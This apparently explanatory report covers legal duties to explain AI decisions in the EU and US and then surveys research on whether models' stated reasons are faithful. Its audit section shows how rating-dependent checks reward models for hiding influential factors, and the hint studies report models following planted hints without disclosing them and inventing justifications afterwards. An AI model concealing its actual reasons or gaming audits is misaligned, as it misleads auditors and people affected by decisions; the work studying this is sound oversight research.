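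The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for certain AI systems. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) explains that these include systems whose developer, or another part of the same business, also built the underlying general-purpose model. A legal assistant sold by a company that trains its own models would be one. When the AI Office checks compliance with the Act, it can order operators to explain their systems and to retain any data it considers necessary. It can also fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies, so an operator could be fined for giving it an invented account of how a system works, even if no law entitled the user to a true one.

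### Legal uses inside and outside Annex III

Point 8(a) of Annex III covers systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. According to Recital 61 of the Act, the classification is meant to address potential bias, error and opacity.

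The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) interpret this entry. They are not binding, and the final version is due by August 2027. The entry joins research and application with "and", but the draft requires a tool to help with only one of them. The draft also distinguishes retrieval from interpretation. A tool that finds statutes by keyword falls outside the entry, while one that suggests precedents from the facts of a case, or draws legal conclusions from several sources, probably falls within it.

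If the backup dispute reached a court, a system that reads the file, picks out clause 9 and suggests how it applies would be high-risk, and so would one that drafts the judgment. A system that transcribes the hearing, or finds every document that mentions a backup, would not be. If the parties went to arbitration instead, the entry would generally cover the arbitrator's system, because an award binds the parties. It would usually not cover a mediator's system, because mediation normally ends in a voluntary agreement.

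Point 8(a) also doesn't cover the tools that the company and its law firm use for their own advice, including the system the company originally asked, because neither the company nor the firm is a judicial authority or works on behalf of one. Much of the use of language models in law therefore falls outside this entry. Other entries in Annex III may still apply to some legal conclusions, such as those about a person's right to asylum or public benefits.

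Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, including those that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. In one example from the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a system that sorts incoming claims by type is exempt unless it also recommends whether to admit a claim. In another, a system that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft has missed is exempt as long as it doesn't suggest answers or otherwise influence the findings. Because exempt systems aren't high-risk, the logging duties don't apply to them, so a court could have to keep logs from a system that writes a judgment's reasons but not from one that only checks a draft for missed questions.

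### The right to an explanation in Article 86

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation if a deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

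The system's role is a question of fact. If a judge's staff adopted a machine-written draft unchanged, a statement that the system only helped with research would be false, however good the judgment. The "main elements of the decision" are less clear, and no court has decided whether they are the factors that produced the decision or only the rule, facts and conclusion on which it officially rests. On the second, narrower reading, an accurate argument from clause 9 would be enough even if the word "backup" had produced the model's answer. That reading is plausible because the wording doesn't mention the model's own reasons, but it would let a deployer hide the kind of bias and opacity that led lawmakers to regulate these systems.

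When a person makes the final decision, an explanation of that decision can be faithful even if the explanation of the model's output is not. Suppose a model's draft relies on an argument from clause 9 that had no effect on the model's output. The judge reads the contract, finds the argument convincing and decides on that basis. The written reasons are then the judge's actual reasons, even though they were not the model's. If the judge signs the draft without reading it, the explanation has no independent human reasoning to describe.

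The start date of this right is hard to establish, but on its face Article 86 already applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026 apart from listed exceptions. The Omnibus postponed parts of Chapter III and, for some systems already on the market, a transparency duty in Article 50. It set no new date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, and the Commission's consolidated text shows no amendment to that article. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also notes that the general date is unchanged except for provisions with dates of their own.

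The right to an explanation in Article 86 may have no practical effect before December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. The exemption for systems already on the market also covers the whole Act, including Article 86. A claimant could reply that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 and didn't. The exemption makes the later date more likely, but no court has tested this reading either.

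### What the GDPR requires: "actually applied"

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, often does. Its Article 15(1)(h) lets people obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

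In February 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what that phrase requires in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarizes the ruling as a right to an explanation that enables the person to understand and challenge the decision. Under paragraph 66 of the judgment, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the person may require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach the result.

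"Actually applied" rules out a justification that merely could have led to the same result. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that if the actual profiling result differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet communicated to the customer, the company had to explain the procedure behind the actual result.

However, the ruling doesn't require the company to disclose everything. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that sent the customer a full trace would therefore fail to comply. An explanation can also be faithful without that much detail.

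According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, the Court also suggested that it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, which resembles a counterfactual test. Suppose an insurer's system automatically rejects a woman's claim and cites a clause about late notice. If the system would have rejected the claim anyway because of her address, the clause did not produce the rejection, even if she was late. The insurer could check this by rerunning the claim with an earlier notice date.

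A deployer may have difficulty meeting this standard with a language model. Credit scoring systems typically combine a known set of factors, while a language model's output can depend on any word in its prompt, and its provider may return only a summary of its reasoning. The Court held that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. How "procedure and principles" applies to a model that writes its own reasons remains untested.

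The GDPR rule also leaves out much legal work. The question about the backup, for example, concerns a company's contract, so the answer isn't a decision about a person. Human involvement can also put a decision outside the rule, but a person's sign-off may not be enough. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where the lender relied heavily on it. By the same logic, the rule might still cover a system if a lawyer approves each of its answers in six seconds, though this extension is also untested.

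### Credit denials in the United States

American law has a more explicit requirement in the narrower field of credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor that denies credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons or say how to get them. Under its official commentary, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

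A bank therefore can't search a rejected application for a plausible reason and report that instead of the actual one. If its model rejected an applicant because of gaps in employment, a notice citing low income would be inaccurate even if the income was too low under the bank's own policy. The commentary also forbids creditors from omitting a principal reason, and it requires them to disclose a factor, such as the age of a car, even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

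The requirement is limited in ways that matter for complex models, because a creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary accepts several methods of selecting the principal reasons from a score. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same denial. Regulation B thus requires creditors to report factors they actually used, but it doesn't fully determine which of those factors count as the principal reasons.

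The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 that applied these duties to complex algorithms. It said a creditor can't excuse a vague or inaccurate notice on the grounds that its model is opaque. Such guidance is easier to withdraw than a regulation, but the duty to report the factors actually considered doesn't depend on it, because it comes from Regulation B and its commentary.

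### Evidence in court and the duties of lawyers

Neither Regulation B nor the GDPR covers a lawyer who uses a model to find an argument about clause 9. In *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), the American Bar Association applies lawyers' existing professional duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must review what a tool produces, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. They may not hand over their professional judgment to it. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets the rules that bind its lawyers.

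These duties concern whether the work is correct and valid. The lawyer has to confirm that clause 9 exists, that it contains the time limit, and that the limit supports the conclusion. False citations can lead to sanctions. But a sound argument doesn't become improper because the model reached the conclusion for another reason. Lawyers routinely look for the best argument for a position the client has already chosen, and the court judges the argument.

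Faithfulness can still matter to the lawyer indirectly. A lawyer who reads only 20 of the company's 400 agreements relies on the system for the other 380. A competent lawyer would test whether the system's answers change when the clauses change, or read more of the agreements.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when a party offers a machine's output as evidence without an expert witness. The federal rules committee published it for comment in August 2025, and under the usual procedure it could not take effect before December 2027. If an expert giving the same evidence would have to satisfy Rule 702, the party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts. Tests of the model's error rate on similar cases might show this, but a persuasive explanation by the model would not. Because the proposal is mainly about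 whether the method works, a judge could admit reliable output without knowing the reasons behind each answer.

Singapore's Ministry of Law published a guide to generative AI for the legal sector in March 2026. The guide addresses lawyers' professional conduct and leaves them responsible for their work. Unlike Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, it doesn't create a right to an explanation.

The table shows how each text treats a justification that someone writes afterwards, without knowing what produced the answer.

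| Text | Who must comply | What they must record or explain | Would a later justification be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | No, the system must log events as they happen; required contents untested |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of most Annex III systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not for the role; possibly for the main elements (untested) |
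| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organizations that make automated decisions about people | The procedure and principles actually applied | No, under C-203/22; use with language models untested |
| Regulation B | Creditors in the United States | The principal reasons for a denial | No, the reasons must be factors actually considered |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Parties offering machine output without an expert | Reliable data, methods and application | No, but proof of reliability might be (not in force) |
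| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Lawyers, through their state's rules | No set record; lawyers must check the output | Yes, if it is correct and valid |
| Singapore guide | No new binding duty; addressed to the legal sector | Lawyers remain responsible for their work | Probably, if the lawyer has checked it |

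## What an audit of stated reasons can prove

Rules such as Regulation B require a company to report the factors that actually produced a decision. Such a rule can be enforced only if someone can check the report, and an auditor can rarely check all of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, study what happens when the auditor can test only some of the reasons a model gives. They use numerical ratings instead of the chain of thought. The model rates each part of its input from 0 (no influence on the answer) to 1 (decisive). An auditor can compare a rating with the result of a counterfactual test, which is much harder to do with a paragraph of prose.

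### Measuring the influence of one factor

The auditor first divides the input into factors, which for the backup question might include clause 7, clause 9 and the user's remark that "our counsel thinks we have to delete it". The influence of a factor, written D, is the probability that the answer changes when the auditor replaces that factor and leaves everything else alone. Suppose the auditor replaces the remark with "our counsel thinks we can keep it" half the time and "our counsel has no view" the other half. If the first replacement changes the answer from no to yes and the second leaves it at no, D is 0.5.

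D therefore depends on the replacements. If the auditor had used only the second replacement, the remark would have shown no influence. The results also depend on how the auditor divides the questions into factors. When Zhang and colleagues merged the five factors in one set of questions into two, the average score for the same reports rose from 0.71 to 0.79. An auditor who never lists the word "backup" as a factor won't discover that it produced the answer.

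Nobody can observe D directly, so the auditor estimates it by running n trials, each with a randomly chosen replacement, and taking the share that changed the answer. The estimate is right on average, but its variance (the average squared distance from D) is D(1 − D)/n. For D = 0.5 and three trials, that is 0.25/3, or about 0.083. Three trials can only give 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the estimate can't equal 0.5. If D is 0 or 1, every trial gives the same result and the variance is 0.

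Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to limit random variation in the answers. At a higher temperature, some answers would change by chance even when the auditor replaced an irrelevant detail, so the auditor would have to rerun the unchanged question for comparison.

### Why the score rewards honest ratings

The Counterfactual Brier Score applies an old rule for grading weather forecasts to these ratings. For each factor the auditor checks, the model loses the squared difference between its rating, p, and the auditor's estimate. A perfect score is 0. On average, the loss for one factor is

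(p − D)² + D(1 − D)/n.

The first term is the loss from a wrong rating, and the second is the loss from the auditor's noise. With D = 0.5 and three trials, an honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 on average, a rating of 0.8 loses 0.173, and a rating of 0 loses 0.333. The auditor's noise adds 0.083 to all three. If the auditor chooses what to check without looking at the ratings, nothing the model reports can reduce the second term, so its best rating is p = D.

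The penalty must use the squared difference because the plain difference can favor a dishonest rating. For example, if D were 0.3 and the auditor ran one trial, the average penalty under the plain difference would be 0.42 for an honest rating of 0.3 but only 0.3 for a rating of 0.

### When the ratings decide what gets checked

An auditor with a small budget who checks mainly the factors that a model rates as important can reward the model for understating its ratings. Zhang and colleagues analyse a rule under which the chance of checking a factor is proportional to its rating. Suppose every factor has D = 0.5 and the auditor can check one factor, with three trials. The honest model's expected loss is 0.083. A model that rates every factor 0 loses nothing, because the rule never selects a factor to check.

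Most auditors would be suspicious of a report that denied every influence, but a selective omission is harder to notice. Suppose clause 9 has D = 1 and counsel's remark has D = 0.5. An honest report rates them 1 and 0.5, so the auditor has a one in three chance of checking the remark, and the expected loss is 0.083/3, or about 0.028. If the report omits the remark, the auditor always checks clause 9, finds exactly the influence claimed, and deducts nothing. The report would then look like a good legal explanation with clause 9 as the only reason.

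Adding a bonus to the score for each reported factor that the auditor checks doesn't solve this, because it rewards the model for listing factors that had no influence. Such a factor, rated p, scores the bonus minus p², which is positive whenever p is small enough.

The auditor can fix this by choosing some factors to check regardless of their ratings, which gives every factor a fixed minimum chance of being checked. In the example where every factor has D = 0.5, suppose the auditor spreads a share *a* of the checks evenly over all factors and uses the ratings to allocate the rest. A report of all zeros now has a loss of 0.333 × *a*, while the honest report still has a loss of 0.083. The honest report therefore has the lower loss once *a* exceeds 25%.

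Zhang and colleagues suggest that a reserve of 10% is enough. On their data it nearly always was, probably because many of their factors had influences close to 0 or 1, where there is little noise. Their formula gives much higher thresholds for weak influences. If every factor had D = 0.1, three trials per factor would require a reserve of more than 75%. This is a problem for detecting bias, because a party's nationality might change only one answer in ten. More trials lower the threshold. With D = 0.5, using ten trials instead of three lowers it from 25% to about 9%.

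Even with a reserve, perfect honesty isn't always the best policy. In the example of clause 9 and counsel's remark, a 25% reserve penalizes omitting the remark, but a rating of about 0.46 does slightly better than the true 0.5 because it lowers the chance of a noisy check. A distortion that small is harmless, but an auditor who wants to remove it too has to ignore the ratings completely when choosing what to check.

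### Tests on five commercial models

Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. The benchmarks covered social bias (BBQ), arithmetic (GSM8K), facts spread over several paragraphs (HotpotQA) and common sense (StrategyQA), but not law. With three trials per factor, the tests took about 70,000 model calls.

They rescaled the score so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible. The averages were 0.965 for arithmetic, 0.783 for HotpotQA, 0.709 for social bias and 0.458 for common sense. These are less impressive than they look, because a model that rated every factor 0.5 could never be off by more than 0.5 and would score at least 0.75 on any benchmark. The models' averages on social bias and common sense were lower than that.

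One low score also shows how hard it is to design a good replacement. In a question about a job interview, Helen did badly on the mathematics and John did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at mathematics and rated the candidates' identity 0, but its answer changed when the test altered identity. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a hidden demographic influence. They may be right, but if the test swapped the two people, it may also have changed who did well, and then a fair model would change its answer too. Legal tests have the same problem whenever replacing a party or a clause also changes the right answer.

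To test the incentives, Zhang and colleagues first computed the best possible ratings for a simulated agent that maximized only its score. When checks depended on the ratings, the agent gave a 0 to 36.9% of factors that did have influence and rated the other 63.1% truthfully. Under the bonus, it inflated its ratings for 63.1% of factors. The match between the two figures suggests that the truthful ratings were all for factors with no influence, which would mean the agent had hidden every factor that mattered. When checks did not depend on the ratings, it rated every factor truthfully.

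The commercial models then chose from a menu of reports, with instructions to maximize their reward. When the menu listed the expected reward for each report, the models almost always hid the influences under the first rule and reported them truthfully under the second. This mostly shows that they can identify the highest listed reward. When the menu left out the rewards and the prompt only described the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. In a longer game, two of the models received their scores over 20 rounds, and they hid more influences when checks followed their ratings. Zhang and colleagues call this directional evidence.

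The models were responding to payoffs stated in their prompts. The experiments don't show that a deployed legal assistant, whose prompts state no such payoffs, hides reasons to avoid an audit. The danger seems greater if a developer uses audit scores in training, because training could then favour omissions even if nobody describes the incentive to the model. Reserving some checks for random selection is a simple safeguard against this.

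### Two clauses that each forbid the backup

D, treated so far as the truth about a factor, can miss a legal reason entirely. Suppose the other party has now asked the company to destroy its electronic copies. Clause 7 requires the company to delete the backup, and clause 9 still forbids keeping it after the project. A system that applies both clauses correctly answers no. If the auditor removes either clause alone, the answer stays no because the other still applies. It changes to yes only if the auditor removes both.

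Each clause therefore has D = 0. The Counterfactual Brier Score gives full marks to a report that neither clause mattered and the lowest possible mark to one that rates both 1. A system that answers no to every question about a backup also produces two zeros, so removing one clause at a time can't distinguish it from the system that applied the contract, but removing both together can.

An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes that are each enough on their own. Lawyers know the problem from the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Halpern (2015) discusses in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* how the test fails when another cause would have had the same effect. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who switch off parts of a neural network one at a time will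 miss causes in the same way, though he adds that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous causes of this kind inside large language models. In a contract, the duplication is in the text, because drafters often protect the same interest twice. Sadhu and colleagues similarly note that when an answer doesn't change in their tests on precedents, the precedent may have been redundant rather than ignored by the model.

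The consequences are more serious when one of the causes is improper. Suppose the system in the earlier insurance example rejects late claims and also claims from certain addresses. Because the woman's claim was also late, changing only her address would not change the result. The insurer could then accurately report that her address made no difference. Changing the address on a claim filed on time would expose the address rule.

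### The cost of testing combinations

Testing every combination would find all such cases, but m factors that can each be present or absent give 2 to the power m versions of the input. A contract with 20 clauses gives 1,048,576 versions, and three trials of each make about 3.1 million runs. Done one after another at nine seconds each, these would take almost eleven months. Testing the 20 clauses one at a time takes 60 runs, and testing all 190 pairs takes another 570. Testing pairs is feasible, but it misses a prohibition that appears in three places.

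Even after testing every combination of clauses, the auditor has to decide how much credit each clause deserves. The Shapley value, from game theory, is calculated by adding the clauses one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much adding each one changes the result. If there are two clauses and either is enough for the conclusion, only the first one added changes the answer. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 1/2.

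In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern proposed a different measure, the degree of responsibility, defined as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor becomes decisive. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. Five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1 because no other votes need to change.

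The measures differ most clearly when one compares two duplicate prohibitions with two clauses that work only together, such as a time limit on "information" and a definition of "information" that includes backups.

| Measure, for each clause | Either clause is enough | Both clauses are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, D (replacing one clause) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |

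The Shapley value detects the duplicate clauses that D misses, but it does not distinguish the two situations. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* that the Shapley value measures contributions and does not identify causes. The degree of responsibility does distinguish the two situations, and the difference matters to a lawyer because striking out one clause frees the company only in the second.

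Formal theories also disagree about what to call a cause. Halpern and Judea Pearl's older definition, set out in *Causes and Explanations* (2013), counts each of two arsonists as a cause of a forest fire, whether one match would have been enough or the fire needed both. Under Halpern's later definition, if either match was enough, the two together are the cause and each is only part of it. Part II of *Causes and Explanations* adds that when one match was enough, either arsonist alone explains the fire. By that standard, a system that relied on both clauses could explain its conclusion by citing clause 9 alone, but that explanation would fail the completeness condition for faithfulness, which requires all the critical causes.

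These theories are hard to apply to a language model. Woydt and colleagues present a method that finds every cause of an event, but the computation it requires grows exponentially in the worst case, and they demonstrate it on causal models with up to 15 variables. The method also requires equations that describe how the variables affect one another, which nobody has for a language model processing a contract.

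Approximate scores take less computation, but they depend on the tool used. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared the words that influenced a model's answer with those that influenced its later explanation. It describes SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, as rigorous but slow, and notes that an earlier comparison of this kind covered only about 100 examples. Two faster tools allowed the study to cover more than 85,000 answers from two small Llama models. On one benchmark, the average rank correlation for the larger model was 0.18 with one tool and 0.42 with the other. A company could therefore make its explanations look more consistent by choosing the second tool.

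A greedy search is often more practical. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used one in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* to find which steps of a mathematical argument a model needed. They removed steps one by one, restoring a step if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. Their best version typically reduced the text to between a fifth and a third of its steps.

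An auditor can do the same with a contract. If the search starts with clause 7, it removes that clause because the answer stays no, but then can't remove clause 9. Starting with clause 9 leaves clause 7 instead. Two passes over 20 clauses take 40 runs if the answers are stable, and the different results show that the contract forbids the backup twice. Mueller also recommends the reverse test, which adds a possible cause where it was absent. Here the auditor would delete both clauses, confirm that the answer is yes, and put them back one at a time. If the system still answers no without both clauses, neither was necessary for its answer, and the auditor has to look for the cause elsewhere in the prompt or in the model's training.

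## Experiments on whether written reasoning drives the answer

Legal AI systems mostly give their reasons in sentences, not in the numerical ratings that Zhang and colleagues scored. To test whether written reasoning drives the answer, researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it, edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or look inside the model to see when its answer stops changing. Nearly all of these experiments use exam questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge with known answers.

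### Hints planted in the question

In the simplest version, the experimenter asks the model a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint toward a wrong answer the second time. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The remark "our counsel thinks we have to delete it" is such a hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that features of a prompt, such as an expert's suggested answer, could change what models answered without appearing in the reasoning. According to a forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, that result refutes the simple picture that the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six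 kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hints in the form of text moved the answer to the suggested option in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to the size of the model. The kind of hint also mattered:

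| What the hint claimed | Cases | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

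These rates depend heavily on how the experimenter runs the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that the judge applied a broader standard. Young also ran each question only once with each hint, so some of the switches may have happened by chance, in which case the reasoning had no influence from the hint to report.

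Many users see only the answer, not the reasoning before it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the reasoning and the answer on nearly the same cases (10,506) by searching each text for words connected with the hint, such as "professor". These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

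The 55.4% makes the answers look more deceptive than they were. In the models with the highest rates, most of these answers were a single letter, which gives no reasons and so isn't a misleading explanation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 answers. The keyword search is also crude, because its list includes ordinary words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can turn up in long reasoning that has nothing to do with the hint.

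Some answers give a justification that is absent from the reasoning, which is worse than an omission. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported the medically correct option, but the model followed the hint and chose a wrong one. Its answer defended that choice by saying that dilute urine leaves fewer minerals to form deposits, a mechanism that appeared nowhere in the reasoning. Someone who received only the answer would have read a plausible medical argument that the model composed after choosing.

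### What silence about a hint means

The percentages also depend on how researchers decide whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. The share judged to acknowledge the hint was 74.4% with keyword patterns alone, 82.6% with the same patterns backed by a panel of language models, and 69.7% with the Claude judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the 12 models with the patterns and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with the Claude judge, at 68.3%.

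The results differ partly because the methods look for different things. A sentence like "the professor says B, but let me check" passes a keyword search, while the Claude judge was instructed to look for reasoning that relied on the hint. For the professor hint, the panel method gave 97.3% and the Claude judge 53.9%. A figure for how often a model "admits" an influence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule.

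Even with perfect scoring, leaving out a hint wouldn't show that the rest of the reasoning was false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to Barez and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which left out the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it omitted the hint.

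They also generated 128 responses per question to estimate how often at least one of several explanations would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the estimated chance of a mention in 16 attempts was close to 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b and below 50% for the other two models. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, more attempts barely raised that chance. Their judge was weak, since manual labeling confirmed only 36% of the mentions it flagged. A client also normally receives only one explanation rather than a choice of 16.

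Their most informative experiment swaps reasoning between prompts. Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.40 on the backup question when nobody mentions counsel. The experimenter adds counsel's remark to the question but keeps the old reasoning, and the probability rises to 0.55, so the direct effect of the remark is 0.15. The experimenter then removes the remark and pastes in the reasoning the model wrote with the remark present. If the probability is now 0.70, the indirect effect, which passes through the reasoning, is the 0.30 rise from the original 0.40.

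With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects clearly different from zero for all three small models on every set of questions, although none of this reasoning mentioned the professor. The written reasoning therefore helped determine the answer. But this is of little help to a lawyer if the reasoning mentions only clause 9 and omits counsel's remark, which also influenced the answer. Whether to call such reasoning "incomplete" or "unfaithful" is partly a question of terminology, and it is both under the completeness condition of Barez and colleagues.

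In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, makes a more practical objection. It asks only whether the chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, and reports experiments suggesting that it might. METR suggests treating the text as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than a narrative of how the model reasoned. If that is right, the text should be most informative when the model can't reach the answer without it.

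Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this idea on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A simple hint stated a wrong answer outright. A complex hint gave a rule, such as an arithmetic expression, that the model had to work out to find the suggested answer. All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without disclosing them. With simple hints, GPT-5.5 gave the suggested answer without disclosing the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint, compared with 5 points for complex hints. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but disclosed almost all of them.

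The experiment can't show whether a model failed to work out a complex hint or worked it out and declined to follow it. Each model was tested on only 60 questions, so small differences between models mean little. Some of GPT-5.5's apparent failures to mention hints may also come from OpenAI's summarizer. Still, the contrast between simple and complex hints appeared in most of the models. Counsel's remark is a simple hint, which a model can follow without computing anything, so these results give no reason to expect a model to disclose its influence in the backup case.

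### Edits to the reasoning

Other experiments change the written reasoning and keep the question the same. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. According to Young, the effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to explain this variation. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the altered step, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. In the backup example, the experimenter might change the model's sentence about clause 9 so that the clause appears to allow backups for ten years. The method tests the condition that Barez and colleagues call causal relevance.

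Their main results come from 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B, an older Google model:

| Questions | Correct before any edit | Wrong answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often an error carried through to the answer. This also held within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of edit stayed the same. Rates there ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for the global facts subject. A Llama model showed a similar trend. A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning followed fewer errors overall and was less affected by difficulty.

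Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to the difficulty of the task and only 0.8% to the type of edit. This probably understates the role of the edit, because its effects ran in opposite directions on different tasks and partly cancel in an average. On multistep arithmetic puzzles, at most 24.2% of continuations ended in a wrong answer when the edit was a misleading sentence, compared with 64.5% when it was a changed number. On school arithmetic, misleading sentences led to more wrong answers than changed numbers did, at 6.5% and 3.9%. The number of wrong answers is reliable, but the split between ignoring an error and correcting it is not, because it changed drastically with the instructions Jia and Mu gave the judging model.

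The edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write. Jia and Mu concede that no model spontaneously inserts the kind of false assertion they used. A model might ignore an obviously foreign sentence and still depend on the sentences it writes itself, or it might follow a planted mistake that it would never have made. When a model recovers from an edit that misstates clause 9, it may have returned to the real wording, since the contract is still in the prompt. The recovery shows that the original sentence was unnecessary, but the model may still have used it in the original run.

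### Reading an answer from inside the model

With hints and edits, a researcher can study the model's computation only through its effects on the text. With access to the model's internals, a researcher can look for the answer at intermediate stages. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

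The logit lens, which Zaman and Srivastava credit to a 2020 blog post by Nostalgebraist, applies that last conversion to an earlier layer and so gives a provisional answer:

logits = U · LayerNorm(h)

Here h is the hidden state at the chosen layer, LayerNorm rescales it, and U is a table with one row of weights for each token. For example, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, LayerNorm leaves them unchanged, and U uses the first as the score for "yes" and the second as the score for "no". If the state is (2, 1) at layer 10, the lens gives "yes" a probability of 73%. If it is (1, 3) at layer 30, the lens gives "no" a probability of 88%.

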